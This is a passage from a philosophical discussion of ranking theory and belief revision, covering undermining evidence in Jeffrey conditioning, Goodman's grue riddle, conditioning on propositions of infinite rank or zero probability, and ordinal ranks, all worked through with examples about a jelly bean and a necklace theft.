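The ranks in the second and third columns add up to 0, 2, 3 and 3. The lowest is already 0, so conditioning on the look of the bean requires no shift. "Not red" now has rank min{2, 3} = 2, so Clara believes with firmness 2 that the bean is red. When she then learns "tinted", 3 is subtracted from the last two rows. Both become 0, which leaves her with no opinion about whether the bean is red. The order doesn't matter, since she is certain of both observations. If she had known about the lamp first, the look of the bean would not have swayed her.

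Plain conditioning is rigid too, but only with respect to "looks red", so Clara's ranks conditional on "red" or "not red" can change. Given that the bean is not red, the rank of "tinted" falls from 3 to 3 − 2 = 1 after she looks, because a tinted lamp would explain why a non-red bean looks red.

Huber expects a thing's appearance to be evidence about both its colour and the lighting. Clara's overall rank for "tinted" stays at 3 only because a red bean was no surprise. If the bowl were instead labelled "lemon and lime", "red" would start at rank 2.

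| Possibility | Before | After "looks red" | After "tinted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, plain lamp | 2 | 0 | – |
| Not red, plain lamp | 0 | 0 | – |
| Red, tinted lamp | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Not red, tinted lamp | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The look of the bean now lowers the rank of "tinted" from 3 to 1 and leaves Clara undecided about the colour. When she learns that the lamp is tinted, she disbelieves "red" to degree 2, as she did before she looked.

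Like conditioning on the neighbour's tone of voice, the repair requires Clara to have a sentence for every appearance and to have ranked it in advance. As Miller notes, it also solves the problem only if nothing can undermine beliefs about how things look. Suppose Clara merely glimpsed the bean and accepts "it looked red" with firmness 2. She then learns that a pill she took confuses people's memories of colours. She had considered the pill independent of how the bean looked, so by the same proof as before, she still believes with firmness 2 that it looked red. She could add "I seem to remember that it looked red", but the same question would arise for that proposition.

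### Miller's finer cells

Miller's own solution doesn't need certainty about appearances. He uses cells that combine the colour with whatever might undermine the belief about it, and lets the experience assign a new value to each. For Clara these are the four combinations of colour and lamp. Her glance should leave "red" with firmness 2 and "tinted" at rank 3, but these two numbers don't settle all four cells. If the red bean under the tinted lamp stays at 3, the remaining cell can have any rank from 3 upwards:

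| Rank of "not red, tinted lamp" after the glance | Firmness of "red" after learning "tinted" | Effect of the news |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Undermines the belief completely |
| 4 | 1 | Undermines it partly |
| 5 | 2 | None |
| 6 | 3 | Strengthens it |

Miller makes the same point with probabilities. Someone who sees a ball may end up with probability 0.7 that it is red and 0.9 that it is spherical. The probability that it is both can then be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, so the two numbers don't determine how one claim bears on the other. The experience has to determine this before Jeffrey's rule can be applied. Like Spohn, Miller therefore thinks that conditioning is only part of the account of perceptual learning, because it starts after experience has changed some beliefs. The update is still rigid with respect to the four cells (red or not red, combined with spherical or not spherical),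 but "red" by itself is not one of these cells.

Weisberg had anticipated this reply, which he calls the appeal to richer inputs. He concedes that it gives the right results but objects that the inputs become very complicated. Clara might be wearing coloured glasses, or hallucinating, or looking at a bean with a red wrapper. With ten such possibilities besides the colour, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells. His more important objection is that someone has to work out what the glance, together with Clara's beliefs about light, implies for each cell. He writes that this is "precisely the kind of work our update rule was supposed to do".

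Miller replies that no form of conditioning can do this, because an experience is not a proposition and so can't be an input to the rule. Even without underminers, a ball that looks red, spherical, dirty, punctured and three feet to the left of a tree requires 32 cells. It is hard to believe that experience alone fixes a value for one such cell, "red, not spherical, not dirty, punctured and not three feet to the left of the tree". Miller grants that his proposal makes the theory explain less, but adds that the rule still determines what happens to all the propositions outside the cells, which vastly outnumber those inside.

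Miller is right that the rule was never a complete theory of perception, but Weisberg's objection still has some force. Clara knew before she looked that every bean looks red under a tinted lamp, and the rank of 3 that makes the undermining complete reflects this knowledge. Conditioning derives the 3 from it when "looks red" is among the possibilities, but with Miller's cells she has to put the 3 in herself. According to Miller, Weisberg draws a milder conclusion in conversation than in print, and favours an objective form of Bayesianism that allows updates directly on perceptual states.

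### Narrower rigidity and conditional evidence

McGrew (2014), in *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean*, objects to a different step. Weisberg assumes that after the glance every belief is rigid with respect to "red" and "not red", but updating one belief doesn't require so broad an assumption. McGrew recommends updating particular propositions instead of the whole system at once. For example, Clara may expect red beans to taste of cherry. The glance doesn't change how likely cherry is given each colour, so she can calculate her new rank for "cherry" from her new ranks for the colours. The same method would fail for "tinted", whose rank given "not red" should drop from 3 to 1. This explains why the rule often works well in practice. Clara must still judge which beliefs she can treat in this way, and McGrew accepts that relying this much on background information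 makes two of Weisberg's other objections more pressing, one about the order of evidence and one about the source of the rule's inputs.

In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow proposes a new rule for cases in which what counts as evidence depends on a background theory. If the lamp is plain, Clara's evidence is that the bean is red, and if it is tinted, she has no evidence about the colour. She conditions separately under each assumption and keeps her old opinion about the lamp. Applied to ranks, the rule removes "not red, plain lamp" and leaves the other three possibilities at 0, 3 and 3. She then believes that the bean is red as firmly as she believes that the lamp is plain, and she loses both beliefs if she learns that the lamp is tinted.

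Under this form of the rule, an experience never changes her opinion about the lamp, which is wrong for the lemon-and-lime bowl. Gallow therefore adds a factor for how well each theory fits the evidence. Huber and Miller both show that the resulting rule is a special case of Jeffrey's rule with finer cells, so it is not the alternative to Jeffrey's rule that Gallow intended. *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining* (Lange 2024) also argues that the case against Jeffrey's rule fails.

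### Goodman's emeralds

Miller defends his proposal by pointing out that probability theory has a similar gap at the start of inquiry. His example is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. An emerald that nobody examines by then can't be both, and people expect it to be green. The laws of probability alone don't require this expectation, which also depends on the probabilities a person starts with.

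Freitag and Zinke (2016), in *Von Rang und Namen*, a volume of essays in Spohn's honour, make a related complaint about ranking theory. They trace the riddle to a puzzle by Sven Ove Hansson about people who hold the same beliefs for different reasons. Suppose a box of stones has a label stating that someone examined them in time. Clara reads the label, sees that the stones are green, and infers that they are grue. Dora reads the label too, but a reliable expert has told her only that the stones are grue, and she infers that they are green. For simplicity, let "grue" mean "examined and green, or unexamined and not green". If all four possibilities start at 0 and each source counts as evidence of value 1, their ranks are:

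| Stones in the box | Clara | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, green | 0 | 0 |
| Examined, not green | 1 | 1 |
| Unexamined, green | 1 | 2 |
| Unexamined, not green | 2 | 1 |

Clara and Dora both believe "examined", "green" and "grue", each with firmness 1. Then they learn that the label is wrong. Clara still believes that the stones are green, and Dora still believes that they are grue and therefore not green. Each keeps the belief that didn't depend on the label. This difference comes entirely from their conditional ranks, and plain conditioning handles it correctly.

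Freitag and Zinke apply the same pattern to the next emerald, which is known to be unexamined. People who judge emeralds by their colour are in Clara's position, so they should predict that it will be green, while someone in Dora's position should predict that it will be grue. Conditioning gives these answers if the ranks for the next emerald follow the pattern in the table. But Freitag and Zinke find nothing in ranking theory that requires this pattern, so the theory can represent the right conditional ranks without explaining why they are right.

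Spohn instead thinks the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" as much as "all emeralds are green", but that people disbelieve the grue hypothesis so strongly at first that it stays implausible. He admits that this initial disbelief is a subjective choice and that the riddle therefore "evaporates only partially". Freitag and Zinke reply that the preference for green does not depend on this choice, because Clara and Dora differ only in how they got their evidence.

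They also doubt that independence between ranks can capture believing one thing only because of another. Someone might read three separate reports, that the stones are examined, that they are green and that they are grue, and believe each claim only because of its own report. Yet no ranking function makes all three beliefs independent of one another. This objection seems less damaging. If each report has value 1, "examined and green" stays at rank 0 and the other three possibilities rise to 2. A reader who then learns that the stones are not examined has no opinion about their colour, which is reasonable because "green" and "grue" have equal and separate support.

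So ranks can record where beliefs about the box came from, provided the reasoner takes each source into account. The step from the box to the next emerald is harder to justify. A person can obey every law of ranking theory while treating the next emerald as independent of all the earlier ones. If she does, she will never form an opinion about the next emerald's colour, however many green ones she sees.

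## Being told something already ruled out

When Clara learned about the lamp, she could stop believing that the bean was red because she had never completely ruled out the other colours. A belief held with certainty can't be given up this way. Suppose the detective starts again from her original ranks and conditions plainly on "not Adam", because hospital records have made her certain that Adam was in surgery when the necklace disappeared.

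| Thief | Before | After "not Adam" | After "not Adam", then "Carl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Beth | 2 | 0 | ∞ |
| Carl | 5 | 3 | 0 |

If she next becomes certain that Carl did it, she is surprised to degree 3, and the rule works as usual. Suppose instead that she sees camera footage of Adam leaving with the necklace. (The hospital had confused two patients.) To condition on "Adam", she would have to subtract infinity from infinity.

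### Surprising, excluded and contradictory news

"Carl did it" contradicts only the detective's belief that Beth did it. "Adam did it" contradicts something she is certain of, but it is still logically possible, and in this story it is true. "Adam and Beth each did it alone" contradicts itself, so it cannot be true.

| News | Its rank | Possibilities that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Carl did it | 3 | One |
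| Adam did it | ∞ | One |
| Adam and Beth each did it alone | ∞ | None |

The ranks alone do not distinguish the last two rows. They differ because the list of possibilities still includes Adam. If the detective deleted him from the list instead of giving him infinite rank, "Adam did it" would also be an empty set, and the two rows would no longer differ. The A-part that Spohn defined in 1988 has this effect, since it gives ranks only to the A-possibilities.

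The detective might also hear of a possibility that was never on her list, such as a burglar. Huber (2009), in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving rank 0 to any possibility a person discovers she has overlooked. The detective would then be undecided between Beth and the burglar. She would not have to take back an earlier opinion about the burglar, as she would with Adam, whom she excluded on evidence.

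### Why the subtraction has no answer

The conditional rank of B given A is the number x for which κ(A) + x = κ(A and B). If A and B are both "Carl", the equation is 3 + x = 3, so x is 0. If both are "Adam", it is ∞ + x = ∞, which is true for every x.

Using a large finite firmness and letting it grow does not give a single value for "infinity minus infinity". In the earlier question of whether the thief kept or sold the necklace, "Adam kept it" started at rank 0 and "Adam sold it" at rank 1. If the detective accepts "not Adam" with firmness n, these ranks become n and n + 1. When she later learns "Adam", she subtracts n from both and gets 0 and 1 again, however large n was. Both ranks approach infinity as n grows, so "infinity minus infinity" should be 0 for the first possibility and 1 for the second. But once both ranks are simply ∞, they no longer show which possibility should get which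 value.

Kern-Isberner and colleagues set ∞ − ∞ to 0 and appeal to "suitable limiting processes". In the detective's case, this value is correct for "kept" and wrong for "sold". Setting ∞ − ∞ to 0 also makes the result depend on the order of calculation, because (1 + ∞) − ∞ is 0 but 1 + (∞ − ∞) is 1.

The convention doesn't make their own revisions work either. The impact factor for "Adam" would have to be greater than κ(Adam) − κ(not-Adam) = ∞ − 0 = ∞, which is impossible. Yet their definition of a revision strategy requires an impact factor for every ranking function and every consistent proposition, and their ranking functions may contain infinite ranks. This limits their result that plain conditioning alone satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an operator that always uses an infinite impact factor cannot carry out a revision that contradicts an earlier one.

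### Reserving infinity for contradictions

Spohn's 1988 paper prevents the problem by excluding the empty set as evidence, because "a contradiction is not an acceptable information". Strictly speaking, it gives the contradiction no rank. Spohn could have assigned it a number larger than every other rank but thought that this "did not look nice".

He had a more important reason for giving no other proposition the maximal rank. A proposition disbelieved to the maximal degree would remain so under all his rules, so the theory could not describe a rational change of mind about it. He contrasts his approach with those of Shackle, who used the maximal degree of surprise freely, and Levi, who assigned it to everything incompatible with a person's "corpus of knowledge". According to Spohn, this is why Levi had trouble formulating rules for changing such a corpus.

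Goldszmidt and Pearl impose the same restriction. They give every possibility a finite rank and define conditional ranks only for conditions that some possibility satisfies. Huber calls a ranking function "regular" if only the contradiction has infinite rank. But plain conditioning makes a regular function irregular whenever it excludes a possibility. Anyone who insists on regularity must therefore either delete excluded possibilities from the list, as the A-part does, or treat plain conditioning as an idealization and update with finite firmness.

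The detective might accept the hospital records with a finite firmness of 1,000, which gives ranks of 1,000, 0 and 3. The footage then surprises her to degree 1,000, and she can accept it like any other news. The drawback is that weak evidence can also add up to 1,000. Under the evidence-oriented rule, a thousand passers-by who each provide evidence of value 1 for "Adam" would bring him level with Beth.

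Huber measures how strongly someone disbelieves a proposition by the number of informants it would take to end the disbelief. The rank is infinite if no finite number would be enough, so banning infinite ranks assumes that enough informants could overturn any belief. This assumption is reasonable for most beliefs about thieves, but less so for the belief that dogs cannot fly.

### A return to the blank slate

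In *Belief Revision II*, Huber allows infinite ranks and adds a clause for conditioning on propositions that have them. If κ(A) is infinite, every consistent proposition has rank 0 given A, and the contradiction has infinite rank. This ensures that conditional ranks always form a ranking function.

His encyclopedia entry has no such clause but makes the same guarantee, which implies the same values. A ranking function must give rank 0 to the proposition that contains every possibility. The rank of that proposition given "Adam" is ∞ − ∞, so ∞ − ∞ must be 0. Every other consistent proposition also has rank ∞ − ∞ given "Adam", so its rank is 0 too.

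The detective's ranks would therefore become 0, 0 and 0. She would no longer disbelieve that Adam did it, but she would not believe it either, because "not Adam" would also have rank 0. This violates the Success axiom of AGM theory, and it conflicts with Huber's own rule for plain conditioning. That rule applies when a person becomes certain of A, which Huber explains as giving not-A infinite rank. The clause gives not-A rank 0, so no set of ranks satisfies both.

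Huber calls the ranking that gives 0 to everything the "tabula rasa". Someone who discovers that a certainty was false may have good reason to start over, but the detective would also forget the footage that made her start over. If her ranks covered her whole view of the world, she would lose that view too.

### Two kinds of collapse

In a note to his 1988 paper, Spohn discusses such a case for the schemes of responses to possible information from which he developed ranks. He requires a scheme to include a consistent response to any information except a contradiction. Others, including the philosopher David Lewis, allow a set of possibilities so remote that the scheme has no consistent response to information that the truth lies among them.

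The two kinds of scheme differ only in how a person responds to being told something she has already ruled out. Under Spohn's version she believes only the news and what follows from it, so "all induction ceases". Under the other version she believes everything, and "induction goes crazy". Spohn calls both a complete epistemic collapse and finds his own "a bit more pleasant".

Translated into ranks, these are the possible responses to the footage, together with the one that the detective's original conditional ranks would recommend:

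| Response | Adam, kept | Adam, sold | Beth | Carl | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the news | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | Adam did it |
| Everything | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | Every proposition and its negation |
| Blank slate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only what is true in every possibility |
| Refusal | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 3 | Beth did it |
| Original conditional ranks | 0 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | Adam did it and kept the necklace |

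Spohn's preference is easy to justify here. If she believes only the news, she at least has the right thief and a consistent state from which she can keep learning. But she loses her opinion about what Adam would have done with the necklace, even though neither the records nor the footage gave her any reason to change it.

### How a program fails

In RankPL, Rienstra makes the opposite choice to Huber. Given a condition of infinite rank, every proposition has infinite rank, including the one that contains every possibility. The result is not a ranking function, because nothing has rank 0. It corresponds to the second row of the table, but Rienstra treats it as a sign of failure, not as a state of belief. Once a program has failed, later observations don't change its state. This is better for a program than a blank slate, which would let it continue with ranks that ignore everything it had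 observed.

But a failure in one branch need not make the whole program fail. Suppose the program makes a ranked choice between two branches. In the first, which is the normal case, the hospital records are correct and the program observes "not Adam". In the second, which is surprising to degree 4, the records are wrong and the program observes nothing. Combining the branches gives Adam rank 4, Beth 0 and Carl 3. If the program also observes "Adam" within each branch, the first branch fails because its two observations exclude each other. The second branch survives, and RankPL shifts its ranks down by 4, which puts Adam at 0. So a program can treat something as certain in one branch without failing as a whole, as long as another branch allows for it being false.

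In RankPL, an observation cannot lower an infinite rank, but an assignment can. Every program begins with all its variables at 0 and gives infinite rank to any other combination of values. An instruction that sets x to 10 moves "x = 10" from infinity to 0 because it changes x. Similarly, the detective can be certain on Monday that the necklace is not in the pawnshop and accept on Tuesday that someone has since taken it there. Adam's case is difficult because the footage concerns the same evening as the records.

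### Refusing the evidence

The detective could also stick to her certainty and conclude that the footage shows someone who looks like Adam. Huber builds this response into his statement of Spohn's rule for uncertain evidence, which requires any cell with infinite rank to keep that rank. His clause about conditional ranks leaves that rank infinite, because the rule adds it to the 0 from that clause.

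Shenoy's evidence-oriented rule gives the same result without a special requirement. If the footage is evidence of value 50 for "Adam", the rule raises Beth from 0 to 50 and Carl from 3 to 53. Subtracting 50 from every rank then returns Beth to 0 and Carl to 3, while Adam stays at infinity throughout. Any larger finite value would produce the same final ranks.

Refusal is right if the certainty was justified, for example because Adam had died a year before the theft, but wrong if the hospital made a mistake. The detective cannot determine from her ranks which has happened. For that, she would need a finite rank for "the records are wrong", but then she should not have become certain of "not Adam".

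### Ranks beyond the whole numbers

Spohn's original ranks were ordinals, which include the whole numbers and continue beyond them. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω (omega), then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and so on with no last one. In another note, Spohn suggests using infinite ordinals for beliefs that people hold stubbornly even as counter-evidence seems to accumulate without limit.

The order of addition matters for infinite ordinals. The ordinal ω is like an endless queue. Adding three people at the front leaves the same arrangement, so 3 + ω = ω, but adding them behind everyone else produces a different one, ω + 3.

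Spohn therefore defines subtraction from the left, so that −α + β is the ordinal that one must add after α to reach β. There is exactly one such ordinal whenever α is no greater than β. This is always the case in conditioning, because the rank of A is the lowest among the A-possibilities. So −ω + ω is 0, and −ω + (ω + 1) is 1. If the detective accepts the hospital records with firmness ω, she can recover everything she thought about Adam:

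| Possibility | Before | After "not Adam" with firmness ω | After conditioning on "Adam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, kept | 0 | ω | 0 |
| Adam, sold | 1 | ω + 1 | 1 |
| Beth, kept | 4 | 2 | – |
| Beth, sold | 2 | 0 | – |
| Carl, kept or sold | 5 | 3 | – |

Adding anything to ∞ leaves it unchanged, but ω + 1 is different from ω. She can accept the footage with firmness ω instead of becoming certain of it, which keeps open the possibility that the footage is misleading too.

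Hunter (2016), in *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision*, develops this idea for evidence that accumulates. His example is a dog owner who disbelieves to degree 10 that the dog is overweight and to degree ω that it can fly. After five reports of strength 2 that the dog is overweight, the owner no longer disbelieves it, and a sixth would make him believe it. No finite number of such reports would convince him that the dog can fly, though evidence of infinite strength could. Hunter calls such a proposition "nearly counterfactual".

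Hunter states that subtraction by ω is impossible to define. This is true of subtraction from the right, since x + ω = ω has endlessly many solutions, but it is not true of Spohn's left-sided subtraction. Hunter's replacement, "finite zeroing", in fact amounts to the same thing. If the lowest rank is ω·k + c, a rank of ω·m + p becomes p − c when m equals k, and ω·(m − k) + p when m is greater. (Hunter's printed definition has c in place of the last p, but his worked example uses p.)

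Applied to the detective, who now has Adam at ω, Beth at 0 and Carl at 3, Hunter's method gives these results:

| Evidence for "Adam" | Adam | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million reports of strength 1 | ω | 0 | 3 |
| One report of strength ω | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One report of strength ω·2 | 0 | ω | ω |

A report of strength ω cancels the hospital records and leaves her undecided, and a stronger one convinces her. But either one also gives Carl the same rank as Beth, because Hunter adds the new evidence after the old rank, and 3 + ω equals 0 + ω. Hunter describes this as washing away the finite distinctions and compares it to the priority that AGM theory gives to recent information, but the footage of Adam is no reason to find Carl as plausible as Beth. Spohn's rule preserves the difference between them by putting the new firmness first. If she accepts "Adam" with firmness ω under his rule,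 Beth ends up at ω and Carl at ω + 3.

Infinite firmness causes a problem under Spohn's rule too. His theorem that the order of two compatible messages does not matter requires their firmnesses to have the same sum in either order, and 3 and ω do not. For example, the theorem does not cover a case where Clara starts with no opinion about her guests, then accepts "Anna comes" with firmness ω and "Ben comes" with firmness 3.

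| Possibility | Anna first, then Ben | Ben first, then Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Both come | 0 | 0 |
| Only Anna comes | 3 | 3 |
| Only Ben comes | ω | ω |
| Neither comes | 3 + ω = ω | ω + 3 |

If Anna then turns out not to be coming, Clara still expects Ben in the second case but has no opinion about him in the first. This difference is hard to defend because the two messages were unrelated.

Infinite ordinals also let a person learn about cases they consider practically impossible. The dog owner may hear that if his dog can fly, it has hollow bones. This should not change his beliefs about actual dogs, but he should remember it in case he ever meets a flying one. Before the report, he finds a flying dog with ordinary bones one rank more plausible than one with hollow bones. Hunter's rule applies the report only at the infinite levels where flying dogs occur, and a report of strength 2 makes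 the flying dog with hollow bones the more plausible of the two.

In the same way, while the detective is still convinced that Adam was in surgery, she might learn that he was badly in debt and would have sold the necklace if he had taken it. A report of strength 2 would put "Adam sold it" one rank ahead of "Adam kept it", so if she later came to believe he was guilty, she would also believe that he sold it. If both possibilities were at ∞, the report would have no effect. Hunter points out that accepting such a conditional takes much less evidence than accepting that its first part is true. He therefore weakens a common requirement, the Ramsey test, under which anyone who accepts "if A then B" and then receives the news A should come to believe B. His version applies only if the news is strong enough to make the person believe A.

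### Conditioning on probability zero

Bayes' rule also leaves the new probabilities undefined when the evidence had probability 0. The probability of B given A is the number by which one must multiply P(A) to get P(A and B), and if P(A) is 0, every number satisfies this. Probability theory cannot always avoid the problem by giving every possibility a positive probability. If the thief could have left at any exact moment within an hour, there are too many moments for each to have a positive probability, so nearly all of them must have probability 0. A ranking function could give every moment a finite rank, such as 0. Huber notes that however many propositions there are, there is always a regular ranking function, meaning one that gives a finite rank to every proposition that could be true.

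One solution is to take conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. Popper functions do this, so they can supply a probability for "Adam kept the necklace" given "Adam did it" even when "Adam did it" has probability 0. Spohn argues that they have the same weakness as layers without numbers. A Popper function determines how a person should respond to one piece of news, but not which Popper function she should have afterwards. He proposes giving each proposition both an ordinal and a probability, but did not work out the details, which he considered straightforward.

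In *Default Logic in a Coherent Setting*, Coletti, Scozzafava and Vantaggi arrange probabilities in layers. The detective's top layer might give Beth 0.9, Carl 0.1 and Adam 0. A second layer covers only the possibilities that the first gives 0, and it might give "Adam kept it" 0.8 and "Adam sold it" 0.2. To condition on a proposition, she uses the first layer that gives it a positive probability. When she sees the footage, she moves to the second layer and thinks it 80% likely that Adam kept the necklace. The condition may have probability 0 but must be possible, so here too she can condition on anything but a contradiction. The conditional probabilities must all fit into one consistent system, so they are not arbitrary.

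A proposition's "zero-layer" is the number of the first layer at which it gets a positive probability. Beth and Carl have zero-layer 0, Adam has 1, and the contradiction has infinity. In this comparison, probability 0 corresponds to any rank above 0, not only to infinite rank. Coletti and colleagues observe that zero-layers obey the same laws as ranks, including the minimum rule and the subtraction for conditional ranks. They conclude that belief revision needs no separate theory of ranks, because conditional probability already contains one.

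Their observation is correct about the laws, but zero-layers do not capture everything that ranks can express. The probabilities in a layer must sum to 1, so every layer contains at least one possibility. Suspects at ranks 0, 2 and 5 would have zero-layers 0, 1 and 2, which preserve only their order. The empty ranks that Spohn introduced to represent distances have no counterpart unless the detective adds possibilities to fill them.

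The standard approach in mathematics goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 book gave probability theory its usual axioms. It treats a proposition of probability 0 as one of the possible answers to a question, rather than by itself. Each answer has its own conditional probabilities. The only constraint linking these to the unconditional probabilities is that their average, weighted by the probability of each answer, must equal the unconditional ones.

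Being told something already ruled out can undo a certainty. Suppose Anna's doctor reads that Anna's first blood test was positive, becomes certain of it, and raises the probability of the disease from 0.001 to about 0.09. Then she notices that she read another patient's line and that Anna's result was negative. "Negative" now has probability 0, so the usual formula gives no answer. But before she read the report, the doctor had a probability for the disease conditional on each result. The test never misses the disease, so the probability of the disease given a negative result was 0, and she can adopt that value now.

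Kolmogorov's constraint alone does not require her to do this. After the misreading, "negative" has no weight in the average, so any probability of disease given a negative result would satisfy the constraint. She also needs a form of rigidity, the principle that learning the answer to a question gives one no reason to change what one thinks given each possible answer. The detective could apply the same principle to ranks. If she kept a note of her original ranks given "Adam", the footage would lead her to put "kept" at 0 and "sold" at 1, as it did when she accepted the records with firmness ω.

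Such a note helps only if the new evidence gives a different answer to the old question. Suppose that, instead of seeing the footage, the detective learns that the records belong to another patient. This evidence does not identify who took the necklace, and its rank may well be finite. If it is, she can condition on it in the usual way, but the rule subtracts a finite number from infinity, so Adam remains ruled out even though she no longer has any evidence that he is innocent.
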